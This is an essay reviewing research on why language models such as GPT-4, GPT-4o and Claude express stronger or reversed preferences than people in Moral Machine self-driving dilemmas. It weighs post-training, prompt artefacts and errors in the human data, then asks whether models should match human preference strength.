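According to its public description, Mistral was post-trained only on example answers, without RLHF, so ratings can't be the only cause. OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released every stage, started at a distance of 0.24 from the target. That distance rose to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after tuning on preferences between answers, and 0.44 after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

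Jang and colleagues also showed that not all additional training has this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 with much more training on ordinary text and code did no worse than the original (a distance of 0.17 compared with 0.20). When they instead added the weight changes from Qwen's post-training to the original model in increasing amounts, the distance rose steadily, and the probability of the most likely answer rose from 0.59 to 0.95.

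In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, the Tulu models lost spread at a different stage. The original model's survey answers had 1.22 times the human spread. Training on example answers cut this to about 0.59, and the preference stage then raised it by 0.05. Training on example answers improved accuracy by only about one percentage point, so the model lost half of its spread without matching individuals much better. A reward for agreement doesn't explain that well. Some of the drop may come from the test, because the researchers prompted the original model in a different style.

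Training on example answers might make a model's answers more uniform because the people who write the examples follow shared guidelines and give one confident answer per question. The model would then be imitating text with much less disagreement. This is a guess, and none of these comparisons tests it.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) makes a similar comparison using factual questions. Qwen3-14B's ten answers to each question fell into 9.3 distinct groups on average before post-training and 3.6 after. However, a model that has learned a fact should give the same answer each time. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) is more relevant to exaggeration. It found that tuned models of that time mostly showed stronger decision biases than the models they were tuned from, and that these biases resembled well-known human ones.

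*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the Moral Machine, which is one of its 20 datasets. The study compared 13 models before and after post-training, scoring how well each version reproduced the distribution of human answers. Post-training raised the score by up to 40 points (out of 100) on questions where people agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which for two options means a 76–24 split. On the most divisive questions, post-training lowered the score.

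Hu and colleagues estimated two opposing effects behind this result, a gain of 6.5 points, which they attribute to better instruction-following, and a loss of 1.7 points from less varied output. They read the original models' probabilities directly but asked the tuned models to state percentages, because tuned models reproduce human distributions much better that way. If they had used the same method for both, post-training would probably have looked worse.

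Besides making answers more uniform, post-training can make models worse at predicting individual people's responses. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested this on data from hundreds of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants. Post-trained models did worse than their originals in three model families. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models tuned to follow instructions, but within the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

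Post-training must change which answers models favour as well as sharpen their probabilities. Binz and colleagues found that models' most likely answers matched people's less often after post-training, whereas sharpening alone would have left those answers unchanged. This agrees with the logistic test of sharpening, in which GPT-4 and GPT-4o seemed to weigh some attributes differently from people.

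The evidence is less direct for moral dilemmas. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) reports asking 22 models 60 times each about dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule might do some good, and surveying 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. People split more evenly than 70 to 30 on 60% of those 20, while the GPT and Claude 4.5 models did so on at most 20%. Sauter and Schirmer think this likely comes from tuning that penalises non-committal answers, but they had no versions of these models from before tuning to compare.

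Three of the tested models were built on the same original Mistral model. Two of them, Zephyr and OpenHermes, gave near-even answers on fewer dilemmas than the third, which Mistral tuned itself. Since all three share the same initial training, the difference must come from their tuning.

Larger models also answer more uniformly than smaller ones. Answers from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters split more evenly than 60 to 40 on about 17% of the dilemmas, compared with 6.5% for models above 100 billion. But the small models' close splits may be noise. Llama 2 7B had about as many close splits as people did, yet its overall preference agreed with theirs in only 30% of the dilemmas. Large models may therefore answer more uniformly partly because they make fewer random errors. Errors in human answers also make people's preferences look milder than they are.

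### Questions that seem to have a correct answer

Takemoto asked models which case is "better for autonomous driving". An assistant trained to be helpful may treat this as a question with a correct answer. A person who finds a dilemma close might choose differently on different days, but a model looking for the better answer would choose the same side each time, even if that side seemed only slightly better. Its answers would then be nearly unanimous even in contested dilemmas, which could explain strong reversals of human preferences as well as exaggerated ones.

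In an early study, *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) put 14 published psychology studies to GPT-3.5. They couldn't analyse six of them because the model's answers had zero or almost zero variation between runs. The questions covered topics on which people differ widely, such as political orientation and moral philosophy. Park and colleagues called this the "correct answer" effect, though the name doesn't establish that the model was looking for a correct answer.

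Jang and colleagues' results suggest that the wording of moral questions can't be the whole explanation. When they asked GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, it answered A all 200 times. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of its answers. Neither request has a correct answer, and both call for variation. GPT-4o also estimated the distribution of answers to opinion surveys fairly well when asked for percentages, but reproduced it much less accurately when answering as individual respondents. Its uniformity therefore isn't simply due to a lack of information about how people disagree.

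Other aspects of the question do affect models' moral judgments. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that small edits to the text of everyday dilemmas had limited effects, while the order in which they asked for the verdict and the explanation mattered more. Verdicts changed mostly in borderline cases.

### Labels and the order of the cases

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, question whether Takemoto's test measured moral preferences at all. They first reproduced his results for Llama 2 7B almost exactly. Then they replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", which changed the model's decisions, often reversing them. Swapping the two labels also shifted its preferences noticeably.

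Oh and Demberg found a related problem in Takemoto's dilemmas, where the attributes were unevenly distributed between the two labels. Suppose Case 1 spares the young in 60% of the age dilemmas. A model that always answers "Case 1" then spares the young 60% of the time and gets an AMCE of 0.2, even though its answers don't depend on age. When Oh and Demberg generated a balanced set, some models no longer had significant preferences on several attributes and appeared to choose at random. They conclude that earlier findings about the moral judgments of language models "cannot be upheld".

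This criticism is overstated for the strongest preferences. If each label is attached to each group equally often, a preference for one label makes the measured moral preferences weaker. If a model chooses by label alone in a quarter of dilemmas, every average marginal component effect (AMCE) falls by a quarter. An imbalance can increase an AMCE, but label preference alone could produce GPT-4's AMCE of more than 0.9 for species only if choosing the favoured label spared the humans in over 95% of the dilemmas. The criticism is more serious for small effects, such as GPT-4's slight preference for large people, and for models like Llama 2.

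Sauter and Schirmer averaged each model's answers over three forms of the question and both orders of the options. If the form or order had decided the answers, these averages would have been close to an even split, but they rarely were for the GPT and Claude 4.5 models.

### Temperature and step-by-step reasoning

A low sampling temperature could also make answers more uniform. Oh and Demberg report that Takemoto used a temperature of 0.6 for Llama 2, which raises a 70% preference to about 80%. But Llama 2 had milder preferences than the other early models, so low temperature can't explain the general pattern.

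Raising the temperature wouldn't easily make GPT-4's preferences as moderate as people's either. If all species dilemmas were alike, lowering its share from at least 95% to the human 80% would require more than doubling the temperature. Jang and colleagues found much larger gaps in GPT-4o's probabilities. On some of their tasks, restoring a 70–30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but the highest available setting is 2.

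Step-by-step reasoning might make a model's answers more uniform by leading it to the same conclusion each time, or less uniform by bringing up considerations on both sides. In *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025), a comparison of 14 models on 27 moral dilemmas, reasoning made models more decisive and sometimes moved them further from human norms. Sauter and Schirmer found little effect when they turned reasoning on for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B. The average probability of breaking the rule changed by at most 2.5 percentage points, with one exception of 5.4. Changes in opposite directions could cancel out in the average, so reasoning might still have made individual answers more extreme.

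Extended reasoning doesn't seem to help models reproduce human disagreement either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.8 on Hu and colleagues' benchmark without extended reasoning and 39.5 with it. GPT-4 already had near-unanimous preferences without extended reasoning, so reasoning can't be the original cause.

### Why only some preferences are exaggerated

A reward for agreement pushes every majority preference towards unanimity. A low temperature sharpens all preferences by the same factor, and tuning on ratings does too if the original model already shares the raters' preferences. None of these explains why GPT-4 gives so much extra weight to pedestrians, or why GPT-4o strengthens the human preference for legal crossing but weakens the one for the young. These differences must come from some other influence that varies between attributes.

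Takemoto's second conjecture is that models may overemphasise Western preferences because much of their training text probably comes from the West. He noted that the preference for saving more lives is associated with individualism, a core Western value, and thought Western text could also explain the models' stronger preference for females. He tested neither claim, and the results for age count against the idea. Awad and colleagues found that people in collectivist cultures prefer the young less strongly, so Western text should strengthen that preference in models, but GPT-4o's is less than half as strong as the human average. Western text also can't explain near-unanimity unless Western respondents are themselves nearly unanimous.

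Another possible explanation, consistent with the formula for tuning on ratings, is that the original model leans differently from people on some attributes, so the same tuning exaggerates some preferences and weakens or reverses others. Testing this requires AMCEs from before and after post-training, which none of the comparisons above reports. OLMo-2 would be a good model to test because all of its training stages are public.

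Companies may also train their models to follow particular principles. In Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually followed the moral rule, while the people surveyed chose to break it slightly more often than not. Newer models from most companies followed the rule more firmly. Training that favours following rules could explain why GPT-4o gives so much weight to whether pedestrians cross legally. Training against discrimination could explain its weak preferences on age and gender, but not why three Claude models strongly favour females and large people.

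*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) offers some evidence that companies influence how their models answer moral questions. It finds that models from different providers differ systematically in how they weigh values such as loyalty, and tentatively suggests post-training as the cause. However, the sample was small.

Ahmad and Takemoto found that Anthropic's models disagreed with each other on whether to favor pedestrians or passengers, and Gemini 1.5 Flash switched sides between versions. Company principles also can't easily explain these results, and it seems unlikely that either company intended them. Post-training may make a model decisive on questions its developers never considered, and which side it takes may depend on details that change between versions.

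## How far the human benchmark can be trusted

The explanations so far assume the human figures are accurate, but those figures could be too low or too high. If people click carelessly or misread the pictures, their real preferences are stronger than their AMCEs suggest, and models may only appear extreme. But a website that makes people choose between a man and a woman may record a preference from people who would rather the car ignored the difference. In that case the human AMCEs are too high, and some models exaggerate human preferences by more than they seem to.

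### Could random answers explain the gaps?

Suppose people answer at random in a fraction $e$ of dilemmas and give their true preference in the rest. Random answers spare both sides equally often, so they pull the AMCE towards zero:

$$\text{AMCE}_{\text{observed}} = (1-e)\,\text{AMCE}_{\text{true}}$$

If people's true preferences were as strong as a model's, the share of human answers given at random would have to be 1 − (human AMCE / model AMCE).

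| Side favoured by humans | Human AMCE | Model AMCE | Random answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 (GPT-4) | at least 33% |
| legal crossing | 0.3 | 0.6 (GPT-4) | 50% |
| females | 0.1 | 0.4 (GPT-4) | 75% |
| pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 (GPT-4) | 80% |
| the young | 0.5 | 0.2 (GPT-4o) | impossible |
| the fit | 0.2 | about -0.5 (three Claude models) | impossible |

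No single error rate fits these gaps, although the same visitors answered all these kinds of dilemma, mixed together in one session. The higher rates also contradict the human data. A true AMCE can't exceed 1, so if a fraction $e$ of the answers are random, the observed AMCE can't exceed $1-e$. If three quarters of the answers were random, no human AMCE could be above 0.25, but the one for species is about 0.6. The species AMCE limits a uniform error rate to 40%, and the human effect of four extra characters, about 0.7, limits it to roughly 30%.

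Random answers could therefore explain much of GPT-4's gap on species, but not its gaps on legal crossing or pedestrians. It is less clear whether they could explain the gap on females. If the human AMCE is 0.3, the other value that Ahmad and Takemoto use, a 25% share of random answers would be enough to explain it.

Allowing for random answers also makes some models' preferences look weaker compared with people's. If a third of human answers were random, people's true AMCE for age would be about 0.75, even further above GPT-4o's 0.2.

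### How often people contradict themselves

The Moral Machine has too few repeated dilemmas to measure its error rate directly, but researchers have repeated questions in similar experiments. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, reran eight published conjoint studies on subjects such as political candidates, immigrants and housing. Respondents answered five questions and then the first one again, with the left and right options swapped. They made the same choice 77% of the time on average, and between 73% and 81% in the individual studies. All had passed an attention check, and none of the 9,472 respondents in the whole project reported noticing a repeated question.

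To turn this into an error rate, Clayton and colleagues assume that each person has a definite preference between the two options but reports the wrong one with probability $\tau$. The two answers match if both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{repeat rate} = (1-\tau)^2 + \tau^2 = 1 - 2\tau(1-\tau)$$

A random answer is wrong half the time, so $e = 2\tau$. A repeat rate of 77% gives an $e$ of about 0.27, and the least reliable study gives 0.32. The next table applies both values to the Moral Machine.

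| Side favoured by humans | Human AMCE | Corrected, $e$ = 0.27 | Corrected, $e$ = 0.32 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| humans over pets | 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.88 | above 0.9 |
| legal crossing | 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.6 |
| females | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.5 |

If Moral Machine visitors made as many errors as these respondents, those errors could explain most of GPT-4's apparent exaggeration on species, but they would explain little of its gap on pedestrians.

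The correction also assumes that inconsistent answers are random error. If an 80–20 split comes entirely from people who waver, the formula treats 40% of their answers as random and raises the AMCE from 0.6 to 1. If it comes from two groups who each answer consistently, the AMCE stays at 0.6. The correction is inappropriate if wavering is considered part of a person's moral view.

A fair comparison would also correct the models' AMCEs, because choosing by case label lowers them in much the same way as random answers do. GPT-4's AMCE for species is already near the maximum, but its AMCE of 0.5 for pedestrians may understate its preference.

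### Errors are more common in close calls

Clayton and colleagues found almost no sign that reliability depends on which options people compare, except in extreme designs. But in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) found that reliability differed greatly between clear and contested cases. In their main study, people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, including six pairs of patients that each appeared twice. In three of these pairs, more than 99% of answers favoured the same patient, while the other three divided people.

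For each pair of patients, the researchers measured how often each person chose the patient they usually favored. This rate averaged at least 99% on the three clear pairs and 86% to 88% on the three contested ones. Only 5 of the 52 people in the analysis never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

Haste doesn't seem to explain people's inconsistent answers. On the contested pairs, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one pair. Misclicks can't explain much either, because people had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to attributes such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list. On the contested pairs, people's answers were less stable when these weights gave the two patients similar scores.

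If we treat every departure from a person's usual choice as an error, about a quarter of answers to the contested pairs and at most 2% of answers to the clear ones were random. Even a quarter is far below the 80% that would explain GPT-4's preference for pedestrians. Choosing between people and pets is a clear case for anyone who puts human life first, so the error rate there may be well below a third. However, Boerstler and colleagues recruited people with good records on a survey platform and excluded sessions with failed attention checks. Visitors who play a game for fun may be less careful.

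The existing Moral Machine data might settle this. Clayton and colleagues also estimate reliability without repeating questions. They plot how often a person's choices on two questions agree against how much the questions differ, then extend the line to zero difference. In all eight of their studies, the estimate was close to the direct measurement. A researcher could try the same method on Moral Machine visitors' choices, although the many combinations of characters would make it harder to measure how much two dilemmas differ.

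The kidney results also allow a comparison between a model and an individual person. On one contested pair, the answers split 53 to 47, but each person made the same choice 86% of the time on average. By the variance formula for repeated answers, roughly three fifths of the variation came from differences between people and two fifths from people changing their own answers. The models in Dickerson and colleagues' kidney study made their usual choice 94% to almost 100% of the time. The models therefore seem more consistent than individual people on contested pairs, though by much less than a comparison with a crowd suggests. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different pairs and the models' figures also cover clear cases.

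People's priorities may also change from day to day. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, compared with 89% for an artificial respondent that always followed one fixed rule.

### Letting people treat lives equally

Bigman and Gray tested the opposite concern, that forced choice makes human preferences look too strong. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed, with a separate question for each attribute. About half had to choose which group to save, and 87.7% of them chose women over men. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9% did so for men and women.

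Bigman and Gray say that their forced-choice results closely match the Moral Machine's, but for gender only the direction matches. Their 87.7% share favoring women corresponds to an AMCE of 0.75, while the Moral Machine's is 0.1 or 0.3. The difference makes sense, because in a crash dilemma people weigh a slight preference for women against other considerations, such as who is crossing on red, while in a question about gender alone that preference decides the answer. GPT-4's 0.4 is higher than the Moral Machine's figure and lower than Bigman and Gray's, so comparing the model with people is meaningful only if both answer the same kind of question.

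In a second study, Bigman and Gray reworded the third option so that the car would decide whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% preferred to spare people who obey the law. In a third study, 89.9% preferred a car that considers only the structure of the situation, such as the number of lives, to one that also considers age, gender and status.

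In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues object that the options favouring one group in Bigman and Gray's first study mentioned killing, while the equal option didn't. They suggest that the equal option would be less attractive if it said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray's own rewording had already lowered support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues also point out that Moral Machine visitors who wanted cars to ignore age could have based their choices on other factors. If they had all done so, the AMCE for age would have been close to zero.

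The reply also presents new data from 585,531 visitors, who could adjust nine sliders after their 13 dilemmas to show how much each attribute should matter, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Equality was the most common answer for gender, fitness, inaction and pedestrians versus passengers, where the AMCEs are also weak, but not for species, number of lives, age or legal crossing. The slider and dilemma results differed clearly only for status, where visitors had favoured people of higher status in the dilemmas but set the slider to equality.

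This is good evidence that the stronger preferences aren't just products of forced choice, but it isn't independent of the dilemmas. Each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's own choices, which may have influenced where the visitor left it. Awad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they looked only at sliders that visitors had moved, but those visitors may still have stopped closer to the starting point than they would have otherwise.

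The two methods' results differ most on age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, while the slider responses favoured the young. GPT-4o's weak age preference might therefore be closer than the human AMCE to what people want from a car. Under both methods, most people wanted cars to ignore fitness and status. If the benchmark for status is zero instead of the human AMCE, the Claude models' -0.3 is no further from it than the 0.3 from people's forced choices.

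Bigman and Gray didn't ask about pets, so their results give no reason to think that forced choice inflates the human preference on species.

### Options beyond the original two

A forced choice leaves out other options besides equal treatment. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, added two options to each of 307 dilemmas, about half based on film plots and the rest on decisions an AI system might face. One added option was a compromise between the original two, and the other reframed the conflict, for example by bringing in another person whom it affects. Five people and 15 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, judged each dilemma.

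| Who wrote the added options | People chose one of them | Models chose one of them |
|---|---|---|
| human writers | 60.4% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5 | 62.2% | 82.0% |

People preferred one of the added options in most dilemmas, so someone who answers a two-option question might rather choose neither. The same is true of models. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B were among the models that rarely used a coin flip in the kidney study, but they often chose the added options here. They may be avoiding indecision while still being willing to compromise.

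People and models chose the added options almost equally often across all 307 dilemmas (61% and 60%), but the models' choices varied much more with who wrote the options than people's did. Choi and colleagues can't say whether authorship caused this difference, because the human writers and GPT-5 wrote options for different dilemmas. A preference for GPT-5's own style can't be the whole explanation, since the openly available models showed a similar gap. The choice rates also varied with the wording of the instructions, which emphasised ethics, feasibility and resolving the conflict.

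The study counts only the most common answer to each dilemma, so it doesn't measure the strength of preferences. It may also have limited relevance to car crashes, because people rarely chose the added options in the film dilemmas where safety was at stake.

### Volunteers, pictures and countries

The Moral Machine's volunteers chose to take part, so they may not represent any country's population. However, the characteristics that Awad and colleagues measured had little effect on preferences. Among the 492,921 visitors who completed the survey, men's preference for sparing females was about 0.06 weaker than women's, and their preference for humans over pets was about 0.09 stronger. Even an all-male sample would therefore differ from an evenly split one by less than 0.05 on either AMCE. Age, education, income, politics and religion also had effects below 0.1, and none of them reversed a preference.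 People who enjoy such a game may still differ from others in ways the survey didn't cover.

The pictures may have caused errors that affected some attributes more than others. A visitor had to notice a red light or tell an athlete from a large person, while a model reads every attribute in words. If half the visitors overlooked the traffic signal, the human AMCE for legal crossing would be half its true value, which is enough to explain GPT-4's gap on that attribute. It seems less likely that most visitors missed whether a group was on the road or in the car.

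Pooling countries is also a problem, because the resulting "human" AMCE mostly describes the countries where the website was popular. Awad and colleagues compared 130 countries with between 101 and 448,125 respondents each, and the largest group made up almost a fifth of all visitors.

Awad and colleagues found three clusters of countries, Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young is much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and much stronger in the Southern one, which includes Latin America. The Southern cluster also has a weaker preference for humans over pets and stronger preferences for women and fit people. Only the preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for legal crossing are about equally strong in all three clusters. For the others, a model can exaggerate one cluster's preference while matching another's. GPT-4o's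 0.2 for age may be close to the value in some Eastern countries, though the published comparison of clusters uses standardised scores that don't convert directly into AMCEs.

### Comparisons that hold up

GPT-4 exaggerates the human preference for pedestrians even after allowing for all of these doubts. If the human AMCE is 0.15, the most that could round to 0.1, and people made as many errors as in the least reliable of Clayton and colleagues' studies, the corrected value is 0.22. That is about half of GPT-4's value, even if its 0.5 was rounded up from 0.45. An option to treat both groups equally would probably lower the human figure.

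The finding that the Claude models strongly prefer large people is also secure, because neither human error nor a wish for equal treatment would produce that preference. If people really want cars to ignore fitness, it is wrong to call this a "reversal" of their preference, but the models are still far more one-sided than people. The finding that GPT-4 and GPT-4o favor legal crossing more strongly than people do is fairly secure too, unless about half of the visitors missed the signals.

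The best-known gap, in the preference for sparing humans over pets (0.9 for models and 0.6 for people), is less certain. Its direction is not in doubt, but its size depends on the error rate in people's Moral Machine answers, which nobody has measured. If errors were as rare as in the clear kidney cases, nearly all of the gap would be real, but an error rate of a third would account for most of it.

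GPT-4o's preference for the young is weaker than the pooled human average in forced choices, but this doesn't show that GPT-4o gives age less weight than people want a car to give it.

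## Whether a model ought to match human strength

Whether a model should match the strength of human preferences depends on what the model is for, so even perfectly accurate human figures wouldn't show that it should reproduce them. A simulated opinion poll is wrong if it overstates a majority, but the fact that some respondents would have saved the dog doesn't make it wrong for a car to always spare people over pets.

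### The argument for matching

Dickerson and colleagues argue that a model's answers should reflect the range of human judgments, including disagreement and indecision. Their argument can be put in four steps:

1. People disagree about some moral dilemmas, and more than one answer is reasonable.
2. A system that speaks for people should show this disagreement.
3. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time hides it.
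4. So the model misrepresents the people it speaks for.

Dickerson and colleagues add that a single recommendation can seem authoritative, which makes it harder to contest. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that tuning a model towards average preferences treats the differences between people as noise, when they are information about what people value.

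People disagree, but not every minority answer expresses a reasonable view. Some of the roughly 20% of Moral Machine answers that spare pets over people may be mistakes, and a model can leave out mistakes without hiding anyone's opinion. The argument for matching human strength is stronger for contested dilemmas, where large groups favour each side.

The argument for matching human strength also applies only to systems that speak for people. That includes a model standing in for survey respondents but not a self-driving car. A chatbot is somewhere in between, because users may take its answer as a summary of what people think, as advice or as the chatbot's own position.

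The argument also doesn't establish that a model should give each answer as often as people do. Suppose people spare the young in 75% of their answers, and a model does the same. A user who asks once gets one answer and no sign that anybody disagrees, because the split is visible only across many answers.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can reflect different views. The table shows how each applies to a dilemma in which 75% of people spare the young.

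| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | Its answer to the dilemma | Does it have to match human shares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | presents all reasonable answers | gives the case for each side | no |
| Steerable | answers from a perspective that someone specifies | always spares the young if told to put the young first | only if the perspective is that of a divided group |
| Distributional | gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | spares the young in 75% of answers | yes |

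The first kind is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. They suggest developers could set a minimum level of support. Sparing the pets would count as reasonable at a 10% threshold but not at 25%.

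Presenting every reasonable answer can create a false impression of balance. One remedy Sorensen and colleagues propose is to state how much support each answer has. For example, a model can report that about three quarters of respondents spared the young, which conveys the strength of the human preference without imitating it. Giving the figure as 95% would be a factual error.

Distributional pluralism suits simulating a population and piloting surveys. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that it would make a model repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and that random variation is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

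Matching human strength also requires choosing a population. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the three kinds and adds a separate question about whether success is defined by the judgments of everyone, of a country or region, or of a smaller group. For example, the preference for the young differs in strength between the Eastern and Southern clusters of Moral Machine countries, so no model can match both.

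### A car has to choose

A car whose brakes have failed has to act, so it can't present several reasonable answers. If it instead chose each option as often as people do, it would spare the pets and kill the people in a fifth of crashes that force that choice, because a fifth of human answers do. People could then die in one crash and survive an identical one purely by chance.

This is the strongest reason against matching, but it applies to randomness within a dilemma, not to every way of matching an AMCE. Suppose a car always does what most people want in each dilemma. If most people would spare the pets in a fifth of the dilemmas, for example when the humans are crossing on red, the car's AMCE for species is 0.6. If most people would spare the humans in every dilemma, the car's AMCE is 1. The car follows the same rule in both cases, so an AMCE higher than people's doesn't show that the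 rule is bad.

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a system that combines many people's views into a single collective choice. They reason that ethicists haven't agreed on principles to program into a machine, so the machine could use these combined views as an approximation that society accepts. They also cite the argument that combining views cancels out individuals' idiosyncratic mistakes.

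They used about 18 million choices by 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors. For each visitor $i$, they estimated a list of weights $\beta_i$ for 23 features of an outcome, such as the number of girls or elderly men and whether they are crossing legally. The visitor prefers outcome $x$ to outcome $z$ with probability

$$P_i(x \succ z) = \Phi\left(\beta_i \cdot (x - z)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. They then averaged the weights of all visitors. In a crash, the car would choose the outcome with the highest score under these average weights.

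Noothigattu and colleagues proved that this outcome would be a winner under many common voting rules applied to the averaged model. In 3,000 test cases with two options, the averaged model also chose the same option as a simulated vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time.

Noothigattu and colleagues' system is designed to turn a divided opinion into one decision, so a narrow preference and a near-unanimous one can produce the same choice every time. They intend it only for dilemmas that a self-driving car can't avoid and the law doesn't settle.

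If such a car sided with the majority on all six main contrasts, like the invented majority-follower described earlier, its AMCEs would be further from people's than a coin-flipper's would be. Distance from human AMCEs is therefore a poor way to judge a system that makes collective decisions.

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) explores a compromise in which voting rules give groups influence in proportion to their size over a series of decisions. Its experiments include 100 rounds of Moral Machine choices, with a model of each country as a voter. Taking turns this way is reasonable when the same people live with all the decisions, as with a city's yearly budgets, but it is much harder to defend for crashes, because each crash has different victims.

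### One child or two elderly people

The strength of people's preferences still matters for a car that makes one choice per dilemma when those preferences conflict. Suppose the car must kill either one child or two elderly people. People prefer to spare the young and to spare larger groups, so the choice depends on which preference is stronger.

The logistic choice model introduced earlier gives a rough answer. The log-odds of sparing the child are those for age minus those for number:

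$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{1+A_{\text{age}}}{1-A_{\text{age}}} - \ln\frac{1+A_{\text{number}}}{1-A_{\text{number}}}$$

People have AMCEs of 0.5 for age and 0.6 for number, so their log-odds of sparing the child are $\ln 3 - \ln 4 = -0.29$, which means they would spare the child in 43% of choices.

| Respondent | AMCE for age | AMCE for number | Share sparing the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.5 | 0.6 | 43% |
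| Invented model: human log-odds times 2.2 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 0.7 | 21% |
| Invented model: exaggerates only age | 0.9 | 0.6 | 83% |

The model with sharpened human preferences greatly exaggerates both preferences but still favours the same side as people. The model that exaggerates only the preference for the young favours the other side, even though both its preferences have the same direction as people's and one has exactly the same strength.

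Sharpening makes no difference to a car that always takes the better-scoring option. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses this kind of rule in an experiment with 137 countries as voters. Each country has a list of weights $u$ and chooses between outcomes $f_a$ and $f_b$ by the sign of $u \cdot (f_a - f_b)$. Doubling all the weights leaves every sign unchanged, but doubling only one can change the choice. Such a car therefore needs to match only the relative strength of human preferences, not their overall strength.

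The human figure of 43% is too uncertain to program into a car. The AMCE for number combines dilemmas with one to four extra lives, but this dilemma involves only one. If the AMCE for one extra life were 0.4, people would spare the child in 56% of choices. The age dilemmas also involved groups of up to five, so the weight of age may differ for a single child. A model with a separate weight for each type of character, like the one Noothigattu and colleagues estimated, is better suited to this question.

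Strength also matters when a system combines different people's preferences. Suppose 60% of voters choose option A 69% of the time, while the other 40% choose B 98% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues' method would choose B, because the B voters' average scores favour B about four times as strongly as the A voters' favour A. If everyone cast one vote for the option they usually prefer, A would win. The method therefore gives more influence to people who answer consistently, but it had only about 14 answers per visitor to estimate how consistent each person was.

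Choice shares aren't enough to settle every trade-off. A car might have to choose between certainly killing a dog and taking a 1% risk of killing a pedestrian. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that the Moral Machine has no information about probabilities or degrees of harm. They also warn against reading shares as values. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that society values the young patient nine times as much. So we can't use the human 80% for people over pets, or GPT-4's 95%, to work out how much risk to a person is acceptable to save a dog.

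### Preferences that may be the wrong target

Some preferences may be wrong for a car to act on, however many people share them, so carrying out what people prefer may not always be the right aim. If it is wrong to save a woman over a man because of her sex, a model with an AMCE of 0.4 for females should instead have an AMCE of 0. Reducing it only to the human value would leave the model still favoring women, though less strongly.

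Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) took this position. Its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and representatives of the car industry and consumers. The commission's ninth rule strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features", such as age, gender and physical or mental constitution, in unavoidable accidents. The rule doesn't mention social status but seems to cover it. The seventh rule requires cars to accept harm to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. According to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, the government adopted an action plan to implement the rules in August 2017.

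The commission didn't use AMCEs, but its rules imply an AMCE of 1 for species and 0 for age, gender and fitness.

| Side favoured by humans | Humans | Implied by the rules | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| humans over pets | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| the young | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | – |
| females | 0.1 or 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| the fit | 0.2 | 0 | -0.1 | about -0.5 |

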